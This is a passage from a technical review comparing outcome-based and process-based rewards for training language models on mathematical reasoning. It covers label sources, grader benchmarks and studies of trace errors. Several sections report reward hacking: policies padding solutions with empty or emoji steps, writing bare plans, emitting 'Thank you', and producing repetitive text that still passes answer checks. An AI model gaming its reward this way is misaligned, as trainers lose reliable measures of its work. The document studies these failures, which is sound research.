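| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (exact match) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

With step rewards, the learner can use the step 2 reward to tell how close each guess was, and the number of rollouts it needs grows only with d². With only the total reward, every wrong guess scores 0.67 on average, so the learner has to try the directions one by one. In 100 dimensions, there can be more than 600 million directions to try.

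This result is compatible with the offline theorem because the two make different assumptions about coverage. No dataset can cover 600 million different first actions well, so the ratio C in the offline theorem would be enormous here. Step rewards avoid this problem because they follow a linear pattern, which lets the learner draw conclusions about directions it has not tried, but adding the two rewards cancels that pattern. Length and randomness do not explain the difference between the result and the theorem, since the problem has only two steps and its transitions are deterministic and known to the learner in advance.

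Fitting step rewards first and planning afterwards can also fail when the learner has to explore. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the best choice earns 0.40 and the alternative earns 0.39. A learner that has tried only the alternative may fit rewards that correctly predict 0.39 for it but wrongly predict 0.38 for the best choice. It then keeps choosing the alternative and never collects the data that would correct the error. Their algorithm avoids this by estimating step rewards and future values together and favouring optimistic estimates.

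### How far the theorems apply to language models

Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so text generation has deterministic transitions unless the model uses a tool with unpredictable results. This simplifies the theory but does not remove the main difficulty, since the hard examples above are also deterministic.

The larger problem is coverage. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and only one rollout can reach each final state. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, state-action coverage then essentially reduces to trajectory coverage. Theorem 1 still holds, but C may be so large that the bound is useless. A coarser definition of a state might restore some of the benefit, such as one that puts all solutions that have reached 96 cookies in the same state. This would work only if nothing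 else about the earlier text affected what came next.

Coverage therefore depends mostly on how likely the base model, the starting point for training, is to write a correct solution. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, an algorithm that uses only outcome rewards needs a number of reward checks proportional to the trajectory-level ratio. If one in a million of the base model's solutions is correct, the algorithm needs on the order of a million checks.

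*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reports similar results for the policy gradient. It analyses a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has exactly one correct response. If the base model gives that response with probability α, the number of outcome checks needed grows with 1/α. In the worst case, with N tokens and k options for each, it grows with kᴺ. A process reward that correctly indicates after every token whether the response is still right reduces this to N · k. For 8 tokens with 10 options each, that means 80 checks instead of 100 million, ignoring other factors.

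They also trained such a model on synthetic prompts with 128-token responses. For 4 of the 32 kinds of prompt, the base model's chance of a correct response was below one in a trillion. Outcome training left these chances at practically zero, while process training raised them.

Their evidence from a real language model is weaker. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model, and its base version each answer 500 MATH problems 64 times. The trained model had higher success rates overall, but both models failed some problems on every attempt. This fits the theory, but the comparison included no model trained with process rewards. Sixty-four samples also cannot distinguish an impossible problem from a very hard one, since a model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt has a better than even chance of failing all 64.

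Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe their barrier as computational rather than statistical, in contrast to the result of Jia and colleagues. Rollouts with enough good actions may contain all the information needed to recover step rewards, but generating them can take a prohibitive amount of computation.

Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap in practice between outcome and process supervision probably comes from the limits of current algorithms. This is plausible for problems the model sometimes solves. GRPO with an outcome reward does not try to estimate step rewards, so a better algorithm might learn more from the same data. The explanation is less convincing for problems the model almost never solves, because a set of rollouts that all score 0 gives any algorithm very little information.

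The theorem of Jia and colleagues also assumes that the step rewards add up to the outcome, so that process supervision measures the same quantity in more detail. Human step labels may add information that is not part of the outcome, such as the rejection of the twelve-day week, which final answers cannot reveal however good the coverage. Such labels can change which policy is best, as well as how quickly training finds it. This helps if the trainer wants sound reasoning for its own sake, but if only the final answer matters, they could steer training away from an unsound shortcut that reliably gives the right answer.

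## Where step grades come from and how training exploits their errors

A process reward needs a grade for every step of every rollout. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, a single training batch for the smaller models held 8,192 solutions, far more than people could grade by hand. Most process training therefore relies on a process reward model (PRM), which needs training labels of its own. Each source of labels has typical errors, and reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write whatever the PRM wrongly rewards because of them.

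### Human labels

Lightman and colleagues released their 800,000 labels as a public dataset, PRM800K, which covers solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they would not favour one method. Before the main phase, each had to agree with the researchers on at least 75 percent of 30 test questions. The researchers then mixed in more test questions at random to catch labellers whose work got worse. The 75 percent threshold gives a rough idea of how noisy even careful human labels can be.

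A grader learns little from obvious mistakes, so the researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have missed at least one mistake in each of these. In a smaller simulation, where a large PRM stood in for the human labellers, this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful. It also skewed the data towards wrong answers. Only about 14 percent of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, so the set has comparatively few examples of bad reasoning that led to a correct answer.

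Their PRM, a version of GPT-4 trained on these labels, reached its 78 percent success rate by choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. It scored each solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, and using the lowest step score instead made almost no difference. Its lead over the ORM grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM reached 72.9 percent, the ORM 63.8 percent and a majority vote 61.3 percent.

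The large ORM and PRM were trained on different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. The researchers therefore trained small graders on identical solutions and varied only the labels, which came from either the large PRM or answer checks. Graders trained on step labels did better at every dataset size, but all these tests measured how well graders select solutions, not how well they work as rewards in training.

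The PRM accepted some faulty solutions even though the model that wrote them never adapted to it. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag, which holds one ball of each of five colours, into Bob's identical bag. Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution gave five ways to exchange balls of the same colour, because there are five colours, and a final answer of 1/6. The PRM accepted this reasoning, which sounds plausible, but two of the six balls Bob chooses from have the matching colour, so the correct answer is 1/3.

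### Reference solutions and sampled continuations

Palandye and colleagues graded steps by matching them against a reference solution. Once someone has written the reference, grading each rollout takes almost no extra work, but matching can reject sound steps that belong to a different method.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to label steps with nothing but the final answer:

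1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step to be graded.
2. Have a second model, the *completer*, finish it N times. They used N = 8.
3. Check the N final answers against the known answer.
4. Turn the results into a label for the step.

They defined two versions of the label:

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation is correct, otherwise 0

soft label = number of correct continuations / N

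The method replaces human labelling with computation. The dataset contained about 440,000 solutions. If each had six steps, labelling every step would take roughly 21 million continuations.

Either label measures whether the completer can still reach the answer, which is different from whether the step is right. Suppose a step contains an error that the completer corrects in one attempt out of five. At least one of eight continuations will succeed 83 percent of the time, so the hard label usually marks the faulty step as good. Suppose instead that the step is sound, but the problem is so hard that the completer solves it only 5 percent of the time. All eight continuations will fail 66 percent of the time, so the hard label usually marks the sound step as bad. Soft labels avoid the cut-off but would still score the faulty step higher, at about 0.2 compared with about 0.05 for the sound one.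 A stronger completer would reach the answer from more sound steps on hard problems, but it would also correct more faulty steps.

Noisy labels can still train a useful grader. Wang and colleagues trained a PRM on hard labels, mainly because these fitted a standard training pipeline, and then used it to train policies with PPO. Mistral-7B rose from 77.9 to 84.1 percent on GSM8K and from 28.6 to 33.0 percent on MATH. With an ORM instead of the PRM, it reached 81.8 and 31.3 percent. Both runs used learned graders, so the result favours step scores over a learned score for the whole solution, but does not show how step scores compare with an exact answer check under the same algorithm.

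### A language model as judge

A general language model can also grade steps when prompted. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a solution wrongly evaluates 0 raised to an enormous power as 1, on the grounds that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. A model with only 4 billion parameters identified that the solution had swapped the base and the exponent.

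A judge needs no step labels, but it takes a lot of compute to run. The 4-billion-parameter grader that Fan and colleagues trained wrote about 1,800 tokens to assess one solution, so a batch of 8,192 solutions would require about 15 million tokens of assessment before each update. An ordinary PRM scores every step in a single pass over the solution.

*ProcessBench* tests how well graders find mistakes. It contains solutions to problems from four datasets, and people have marked the first wrong step in each flawed one. A grader's F1 score combines two accuracies: how often it names exactly the right step in flawed solutions, and how often it passes sound solutions. The combination is a harmonic mean, so a grader that passes everything gets 0. Fan and colleagues report these scores, among others:

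| Grader | Source of its step grades | GSM8K | Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | Human labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd data | Sampled continuations | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Prompted judge | 64.8 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | Prompted judge | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
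| o1-mini | Prompted judge | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The first two graders started from the same model. The one trained on sampled continuations does almost as well as the other on easy problems but very badly on hard ones, as expected if its labels depend on what the completer can solve. Better methods narrow the gap. SCAN, which filters noise from sampled labels, averaged 61.7 with a newer base model, but its score also fell from 81.3 on GSM8K to 45.0 on Omni-MATH.

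Judges also get worse as problems get harder, though less steeply. They have biases unrelated to mathematics too. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists a preference for the judge's own output and sensitivity to the order of the candidates. The first would matter most when the judge and the policy are closely related models.

### Graders trained without step labels

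Final answers are easy to check, so several methods try to extract step grades from an outcome reward model (ORM), which is trained only on whole-solution labels. AutoPSV grades a step by how much it changes the ORM's confidence. ImplicitPRM builds the ORM so that its scores for partial solutions can serve as Q-values, and the training method PRIME applies the same idea to policies. These graders find mistakes poorly. When trained on 197,000 labelled solutions, AutoPSV averaged 45.3 on ProcessBench and ImplicitPRM averaged 41.5.

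Fan and colleagues got much better results with 3,200 solutions by making the grader reason in writing. Their method, TIPS, has a language model reason through a solution, label each step and then predict whether the whole solution is correct. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, and nothing checks the step labels. GRPO then reinforces everything the model wrote before a correct prediction, including the checking that led to it. After this training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 63.8 to 77.7 on ProcessBench, and a version of the model built for longer reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2.

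They support the method with an inequality. Let Z be the grader's written thoughts, Y the true step grades, D the true outcome, R the grader's internal representation of the solution before it starts thinking, and Pₑ the share of its predictions that are wrong. Then

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the thoughts carry about the step grades. The right side is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, minus a deduction for wrong predictions and minus the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the step grades are known. Suppose the outcome is initially as uncertain as a coin toss, which is 1 bit, and the grader's predictions end up wrong 10 percent of the time, which subtracts 0.47 bits. If the step grades fully determine the outcome, the thoughts must carry at least 0.53 bits about them. If the step grades leave half a bit of uncertainty,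 that minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

The evidence that TIPS teaches step checking is the rise in ProcessBench scores, not the inequality. Because the outcome is binary, the inequality guarantees at most 1 bit of information, and locating a mistake among many steps can take more. Thoughts that contained only a correct verdict, without indicating where the mistake was, would still satisfy the inequality.

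That rise did not last when Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its predictions of the outcome improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. They suggest that it learned a shortcut for recognising wrong solutions without properly checking the steps. A version of the same model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures and kept its gains. Written reasoning was also essential. When the prompt asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct for labels alone, training raised its ProcessBench score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9, and its outcome predictions got worse.

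The method also helped less with agents that use tools. Accuracy at finding the first wrong step rose by 2.5 to 5.4 points on average, and one model got worse on one of the four datasets. An agent may fail because it never ran a necessary search. The record then contains no clearly wrong step, so knowing that the attempt failed gives little guidance about which steps to mark down.

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, also did without final answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and use the probability a language model gives each sign. Suppose the model gives a plus sign probability 0.9 after step 1, 0.2 after step 2 and 0.5 after step 3. The score for "first mistake at step 2" is log 0.9 + log 0.8 = −0.33, while the score for "no mistake" is log 0.9 + log 0.2 + log 0.5 = −2.41. The method scores several solutions in one long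 text, so that the earlier ones act as examples for the later ones, and then trains a PRM to choose positions with high scores. This joint score can be spuriously high when every solution gets the same error position, so the researchers added a correction.

The resulting grader, uPRM, scored 58.3 on GSM8K and 39.8 on Omni-MATH, while the same language model judging one solution at a time scored 49.8 and 26.6. TIPS scored much higher than uPRM, but uPRM can learn from problems with no known answers.

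A grader that is better at finding mistakes is not necessarily better at choosing solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten graders each choose among eight solutions to competition problems. Their average accuracy ranged only from 60.0 to 60.8 percent, although perfect choices would have given 69.1. A grader trained on PRM800K and one trained on Math-Shepherd labels tied at 60.4. Likewise, TIPS raised the longer-reasoning model's ProcessBench score by 25 points, but when Fan and colleagues used it to choose among eight solutions, accuracy rose only from 72.8 to 73.3 percent.

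### Padding a summed reward

Training exposes a grader's errors more than either test does, as the empty steps reported in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* show. The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO on the sum of two rewards. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score of up to 1 point, so six steps scored at 0.95 each earned more than a correct answer.

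The policy learned to raise its total score by adding steps with little content. Asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, it wrote "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, then "Find known numbers" at 0.97 and "Establish formula" at 0.96. Many more steps followed, and eventually each was just a single word or an emoji. Some of the late steps scored as little as 0.12, but they still added to the total, which reached 146. Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9 percent before training to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training data, while training on correct answers alone raised it to 30.6 percent.

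The PRM's labels came from sampled continuations, which helps explain the high scores. Writing "Understand pattern" does not make the right answer any harder to reach, so by that standard the step is not an error. Much of the problem comes from rewarding the step every time it is repeated.

Some common remedies proved inadequate. Normalising the PRM scores delayed the damage, but accuracy still fell from 29.7 percent after two passes through the data to 12.4 percent after five. The researchers also padded correct solutions with nonsense or repeated lines. A padded version could still score higher than the original when the reward was divided by length or reduced by a fixed penalty per step.

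They proposed two repairs. *Clip* subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

Clip: r′ₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0)

*Delta* subtracts the score of the next step. For a solution with K steps,

Delta: r′ₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, r′ₖ = rₖ for k = K − 1, and r′ₖ = 0 for k = K

The last step gets nothing from the PRM because the answer check already grades it. For a solution with four steps and a threshold of 0.8, the repairs work out as follows:

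| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Clip | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Delta | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

Under Clip, an extra step scored 0.95 adds nothing to the total, and an extra step scored 0.12 lowers the total by 0.68. But steps can only lose points, so a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances to lose them. Under Delta, most of the terms cancel, and the total always equals the first step's score. The rewards from any later step onward likewise sum to that step's score, so adding steps after it cannot raise its credit. Delta differs from rewarding progress, which would subtract the previous score instead of the next one.

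Clip alone brought accuracy back to 30.3 percent, Delta alone to 30.7 and the two together to 31.4. Rewarding only correct answers gave 30.6 percent, so each repair alone removed all or nearly all the harm, and the two together added 0.8 points. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, adding the repaired step scores to the answer reward improved results on nearly every measure, so the small benefit is probably real.

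### Planning without solving

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw a similar collapse with a grader trained on human labels. They trained a PRM on PRM800K, used it to reward Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems, and added up the step scores in the usual way. Training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5 percent before training to around 30 percent. Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

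One of their training examples shows the mechanism. The policy had to rotate a complex number around a point, and it wrote three planning steps and six solution steps, some of which were wrong. The PRM gave the planning steps high scores because they contained nothing that could be wrong. With summed scores, the first planning step got an advantage of +2.54 and the first wrong step got −1.07. The update therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely, even though the attempt had failed. After enough such updates, the policy wrote plans but never solved the problem.

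Their repair gives each step the lowest score still to come. If step w has the lowest score in a solution with n steps, the credit for step t is

Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w

In practice, training uses a smooth approximation of the minimum that multiplies each score by a weight, with nearly all the weight on the lowest scores. Ordinary training code can therefore still add up the results. In the rotation example, the minimum gave every step a negative advantage, from −0.05 to −0.32, with the largest penalty on the first wrong step.

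A small example shows what the minimum fixes and what it leaves alone. Scores here run from −1 to 1.

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, then a correct solution | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Plan, then a mistake | 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, −0.7 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Two planning steps only | 0.9, 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Ten planning steps only | 0.9 ten times | 9.0 | 0.9 |

With the sum, ten planning steps earn almost three times as much as a correct solution. The failed attempt also reinforces planning, because the credit for its four steps is 1.7, 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7. With the minimum, extra planning steps earn nothing, and all four steps of the failed attempt get −0.7, so failed attempts no longer push the policy towards planning. But a bare plan still scores 0.9 and a correct solution only 0.7, because the grader cannot detect that the plan does not lead to a solution.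 If the policy happens to write bare plans often enough, the minimum will reinforce them too.

In one run by Cheng and colleagues, training with the minimum step score stayed stable for over 200 training steps and then failed at about step 270. The policy had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step using only the text up to that point, with no information about whether anything follows, so it gave these responses high scores. In another run, they subtracted the average step score of the other solutions from each step's score. This penalised solutions with many steps, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into one step, which left no separate steps to grade.

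Before it failed, the minimum-based reward worked about as well as checking answers. The best saved version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3 percent on the five benchmarks, against 48.3 percent with answer checks alone. The runs with PRM scores also needed about 30 percent as many updates to reach the same accuracy on MATH problems. Choosing the best saved version hides the later collapse, so a trainer would need some true answers to know when to stop. Adding answer checks on a tenth of the problems kept the minimum-based training stable and raised the average to 53.3 percent, although a single benchmark accounts for most of that gain.

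### DeepSeek's objections to process reward models

*DeepSeek-R1* lists PRMs among its developers' unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define. It is also hard to tell whether a given step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. The third reason is reward hacking, which the paper calls inevitable with a learned PRM. The developers add that their failure does not mean PRMs can't work.

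One possible reply is that the hacking comes from using learned graders and adding up their scores, not from grading steps itself. DeepSeek's experience with other rewards supports part of this. For general requests, where no program could check the result, the developers used a learned model of human preferences that did not grade individual reasoning steps. They found that long training on it could also lead to reward hacking, so they used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

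Cases where a program checks the steps are a better test. In the synthetic experiment by Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, the step reward indicated exactly whether the response was still correct. Process training improved success where outcome training had almost no effect, as we would expect if the reply is right. But each prompt in that experiment had only one correct response, so padding could not increase the reward.

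Ordinary arithmetic is harder to reward step by step. If a program gave a point for every true equation in a solution to the cookie problem, the policy could write 1 + 1 = 2 a hundred times and collect a hundred points, even though every grade would be correct. If the reward were instead the share of written equations that are true, the policy could write 4 × 2 = 8 and stop with a perfect score. Giving points only for equations in a reference solution would prevent both exploits, but it would again penalise other valid methods.

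The reply is therefore right that summing step grades rewards padding even when every grade is correct, but only partly right about learned graders. Grading with an exact program removes mistaken grades, but someone still has to specify which true steps count as progress, and for most reasoning no program can do that. Some methods count step grades only when the final answer is right, so the model at least gains nothing by stopping early.

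Exact answer checks also have weaknesses. In one run by Cheng and colleagues that combined answer checks with double-weighted PRM scores, the policy began to produce long, repetitive responses that still ended in the right answer. The verifier passed them, and training collapsed within five updates. Giving responses detected as repetitive a reward of 0 helped little, because the policy produced other forms of repetition that the detector missed.

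### Graders that last longer in training

A PRM learns from one set of solutions but then grades a policy that keeps changing. Pan, Liang and Lin point out that every new sequence of tokens is a new state, so the PRM must extrapolate further and further from its training data. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports that when a PRM was trained on 10,000 rollouts, its scores on validation data kept rising throughout the policy's training, while the policy's actual success rate peaked and then declined. The paper attributes this to the policy's drift and the small number of rollouts. Its method retrains the PRM on rollouts from each new policy, which uses resources that DeepSeek wanted to save.

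PRMs that write out an assessment might also help. Cheng and colleagues suggest them because they could take account of the whole response and might detect that "Thank you" does not solve the problem. Fan and colleagues trained graders of this kind, but their main experiments test the graders on finding mistakes and choosing solutions, not on training a policy.

Gadetsky and colleagues trained policies using the minimum-based method of Cheng and colleagues. They compared uPRM with a PRM of the same design trained on the human labels in PRM800K. With the human-label PRM, training collapsed in fewer than 50 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and after several hundred for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. With uPRM, both runs finished without any sign of reward hacking, and the smaller model averaged about 47 percent on three benchmarks, against 43 percent when trained on answer checks. Qwen2.5-7B,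 a general model without special mathematical training, eventually exploited both PRMs.

This result weakens the claim that reward hacking is inevitable with a learned PRM, at least for training runs of this length. It also shows how hard it is to predict which grader will last in training. The human-label grader and uPRM did almost equally well at choosing among eight solutions, scoring 60.0 and 60.1 percent. Cheng and colleagues trained their own grader on the same human labels and used it with the same method and policy model, yet it lasted until about step 270. Gadetsky and colleagues investigated why uPRM is robust but have not fully explained it.

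## Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

An exact answer check avoids the errors of a learned grader, but it accepts any reasoning that ends in the right answer. In the cookie problem, it rewards the attempt in which a week has twelve days. How often it rewards flawed reasoning depends on how easily such reasoning can reach the right answer and how often the policy reasons soundly.

### The odds of a lucky answer

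Suppose that a share v of a policy's traces are valid and always give the right answer. The others are invalid and give the right answer only by luck, with probability g. Then

valid share of rewarded traces = v / (v + (1 − v) · g)

If 400 of 1,000 traces are valid and the answer is a number that invalid traces reach 1 percent of the time, the reward goes to the 400 valid traces and 6 invalid ones, so 98.5 percent of the rewarded traces are valid. If the answer is a choice between two options, the reward goes to 300 invalid traces, and the share of rewarded traces that are valid falls to 57 percent.

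| Chance that an invalid trace is right | Valid share of rewarded traces, if 40% of all traces are valid | The same, if 5% of all traces are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (a number) | 98.5% | 84% |
| 25% (four options) | 73% | 17% |
| 50% (two options) | 57% | 10% |

The last column represents a harder problem with the same form of answer. The policy rarely reasons soundly on it, so lucky traces make up a larger share of those the check rewards.

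Flawed reasoning can be more common among right answers than expected from the form of the answer, because not all real errors are guesses. The twelve-day week leads to the right answer every time, and a model may also remember an answer from its training data and write plausible steps around it.

### Human checks of reasoning on GSM8K

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, used human annotators to measure the problem. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K. For the outcome-based version, they showed the model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and trained it to imitate those with the right final answer. They ran five rounds of this method, called *expert iteration*, and kept the best model. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate GSM8K's own worked solutions, which provide hundreds of tokens of supervision per problem,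 compared with one to four for a final answer.

At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions and a majority vote chose the answer. The outcome-based model got 23.5 percent of final answers wrong and the imitating model 22.3 percent, so the outcome-based model did almost as well with less supervision. The annotators then measured *trace error*, the share of right answers whose trace contains at least one wrong step. It was 19.8 percent for the outcome-based model and 11.4 percent for the imitating one.

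In one of the faulty traces, the model had to work out how many face masks Tyrion uses every 2 days if he uses 6 a day. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the right answer, 12.

Reward models lowered both kinds of error. In this table, "answer check" means expert iteration on correct final answers. The low end of each range counts only errors that both annotators of a trace saw, and the high end counts errors that either saw.

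| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples, then answer check | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Imitation, then answer check | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
| Five examples, then answer check | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Five examples, then ORM reward | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
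| Imitation | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Imitation | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Imitation, then answer check | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Imitation, then ORM reward | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Imitation, then PRM reward | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

An ORM learns only from final answers, so it is surprising that it improves the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions after each step with two sets of labels. The predictions matched human labels for whether the steps so far were correct 85 percent of the time, but they matched the ORM's own training labels, which recorded whether the final answer was right, only 77 percent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer and comparing. The ORM had in effect learned to grade the process, which may also be why training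 against it worked better than training against the true answers.

The ranges are wide. The gap between 19.8 and 11.4 percent has the same direction whether one annotator or both must see the error, but the gap between 12.4 and 5.5 percent reverses when both must agree. The model trained on the answer check then has slightly fewer trace errors, 2.1 percent against 2.6. Each estimate also comes from only 200 solutions.

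The table's headline figures are also weaker evidence about rewards than they appear, because imitating worked solutions is process-based supervision but involves no reward. The models in the last three rows start from the same imitating model and differ in the reward, with trace error rates of 3.7, 3.4 and 3.8 percent. Once the model had learned from good worked solutions and a reward model chose among its attempts, the choice of reward made no measurable difference to the soundness of its reasoning.

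Sound reasoning helped when the system could decline to answer. With the imitating model and the PRM, declining the least certain 30 percent of problems cut wrong answers from 14.1 to 2.7 percent, a fivefold reduction, compared with about threefold for the outcome-trained model. A reward model may separate right answers from wrong ones more accurately when wrong answers reliably come with wrong steps, although Uesato and colleagues say this needs more investigation.

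### When a final answer is enough

Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics may be a special case. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, so rewarding correct answers also favours correct steps, and an ORM trained to predict whether answers are correct can learn to grade steps too. In other fields, bad behaviour may help to produce a highly rated result.

Their rule of thumb is to use outcome-based feedback only for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success. Chip layout is a good candidate because engineers can measure a layout's power consumption and area without explaining how to design it. Answering factual questions is a poor candidate because even a correct answer is hard to rely on if the user can't see the sources that led to it. In teaching, the steps are part of what the student needs. They also favor grading the process because it gives a system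 less incentive to tamper with the measure of success.

This rule depends mostly on whether the check is complete. The answer check on GSM8K is reliable, and it is complete for someone who wants only the number. But a student who wants to know why Tyrion needs 12 masks also needs correct reasoning, which the check doesn't measure.

### Judging pairs of responses

A *generative reward model* reads two responses to a request, writes a critique of them and picks the better one. Developers often train such models by checking only whether they pick the same response as a human, and there are only two to pick from. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this task with mathematics. It used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to compare mathematical solutions with reference solutions, and critiques with ones that people had written for the same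 pairs of responses.

Mismatches between answer and reasoning were reportedly extremely rare for every model on 500 MATH problems. When models chose between two answers, however, flawed critiques accompanied 26 percent of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 percent by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent by a 7-billion-parameter judge. In one example, a model correctly preferred the first of two answers about the French Revolution, but praised its structure and called both factually correct. The human critic preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

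Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of possible answers, and a coin-toss calculation gives roughly the right size of effect. If a judge picks at random when it lacks a sound critique, it should make about as many lucky choices as wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on 82 percent of these pairs and wrongly on 18 percent, so about 18 of every 82 correct choices, or 22 percent, would be luck. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same calculation gives 24 percent.

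The measured rates are higher, which may be partly due to how they were measured. A critique failed if its main points differed too much from those of one human critic, so a judge could fail even if it identified a different but real fault. On 49 hand-labelled examples, Gemini's comparisons agreed with the researchers' verdicts 80 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the similarity measure.

In mathematics, developers can avoid the problem by removing multiple-choice questions from the training data or rewriting them so that the model has to supply the answer. A task that asks the model to compare two responses can't be rewritten this way, so Wang and colleagues instead gave correct choices a bonus when the critique resembled a human one. The better critiques also led to better choices, raising accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points on all seven benchmarks they tried.

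### Harder mathematics

Mathematics looks less safe once the problems get harder. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, built their test for graders from the solutions of twelve open models, which people with doctoral-level training annotated. Three annotators had to agree before a solution entered the benchmark. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with a wrong step was

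| Problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

The rate rose with difficulty for all the models. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend when people annotated correct answers from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. As valid solutions become rarer, a larger share of the right answers come from flawed ones, as the last column of the first table shows.

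Part of the increase may come from Zheng and colleagues counting missing justification as an error, since an olympiad problem usually demands more justification than a simple arithmetic word problem. They also discarded about 30 percent of solutions, mostly because the annotators could not agree, and agreement was harder to reach on the difficult problems.

Their 18.8 percent for MATH is hard to reconcile with the "extremely low" rate that Wang and colleagues report on problems from the same collection. The two studies used different models and graders. Agreement among three experts is better evidence than one model's comparison with a reference solution, so the safest reading is that right answers nearly always come with sound steps in school arithmetic, but much less reliably in competition problems.

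### Whether outcome training improves reasoning

An answer check that rewards some bad reasoning may still improve reasoning overall if it rewards good reasoning more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) that answer checks have this effect.

Wen and colleagues dispute the conclusion, also drawn in *DeepSeekMath*, that training mainly brings out correct answers the model could already produce. The evidence for that conclusion is that the untrained base model often catches up with the trained one on *Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of K attempts gets the right answer, when K is large enough. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the base model's right answers are accidents. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64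 percent of the time.

Their measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning, or "chain of thought", are correct. If D of G sampled attempts meet both conditions, then

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

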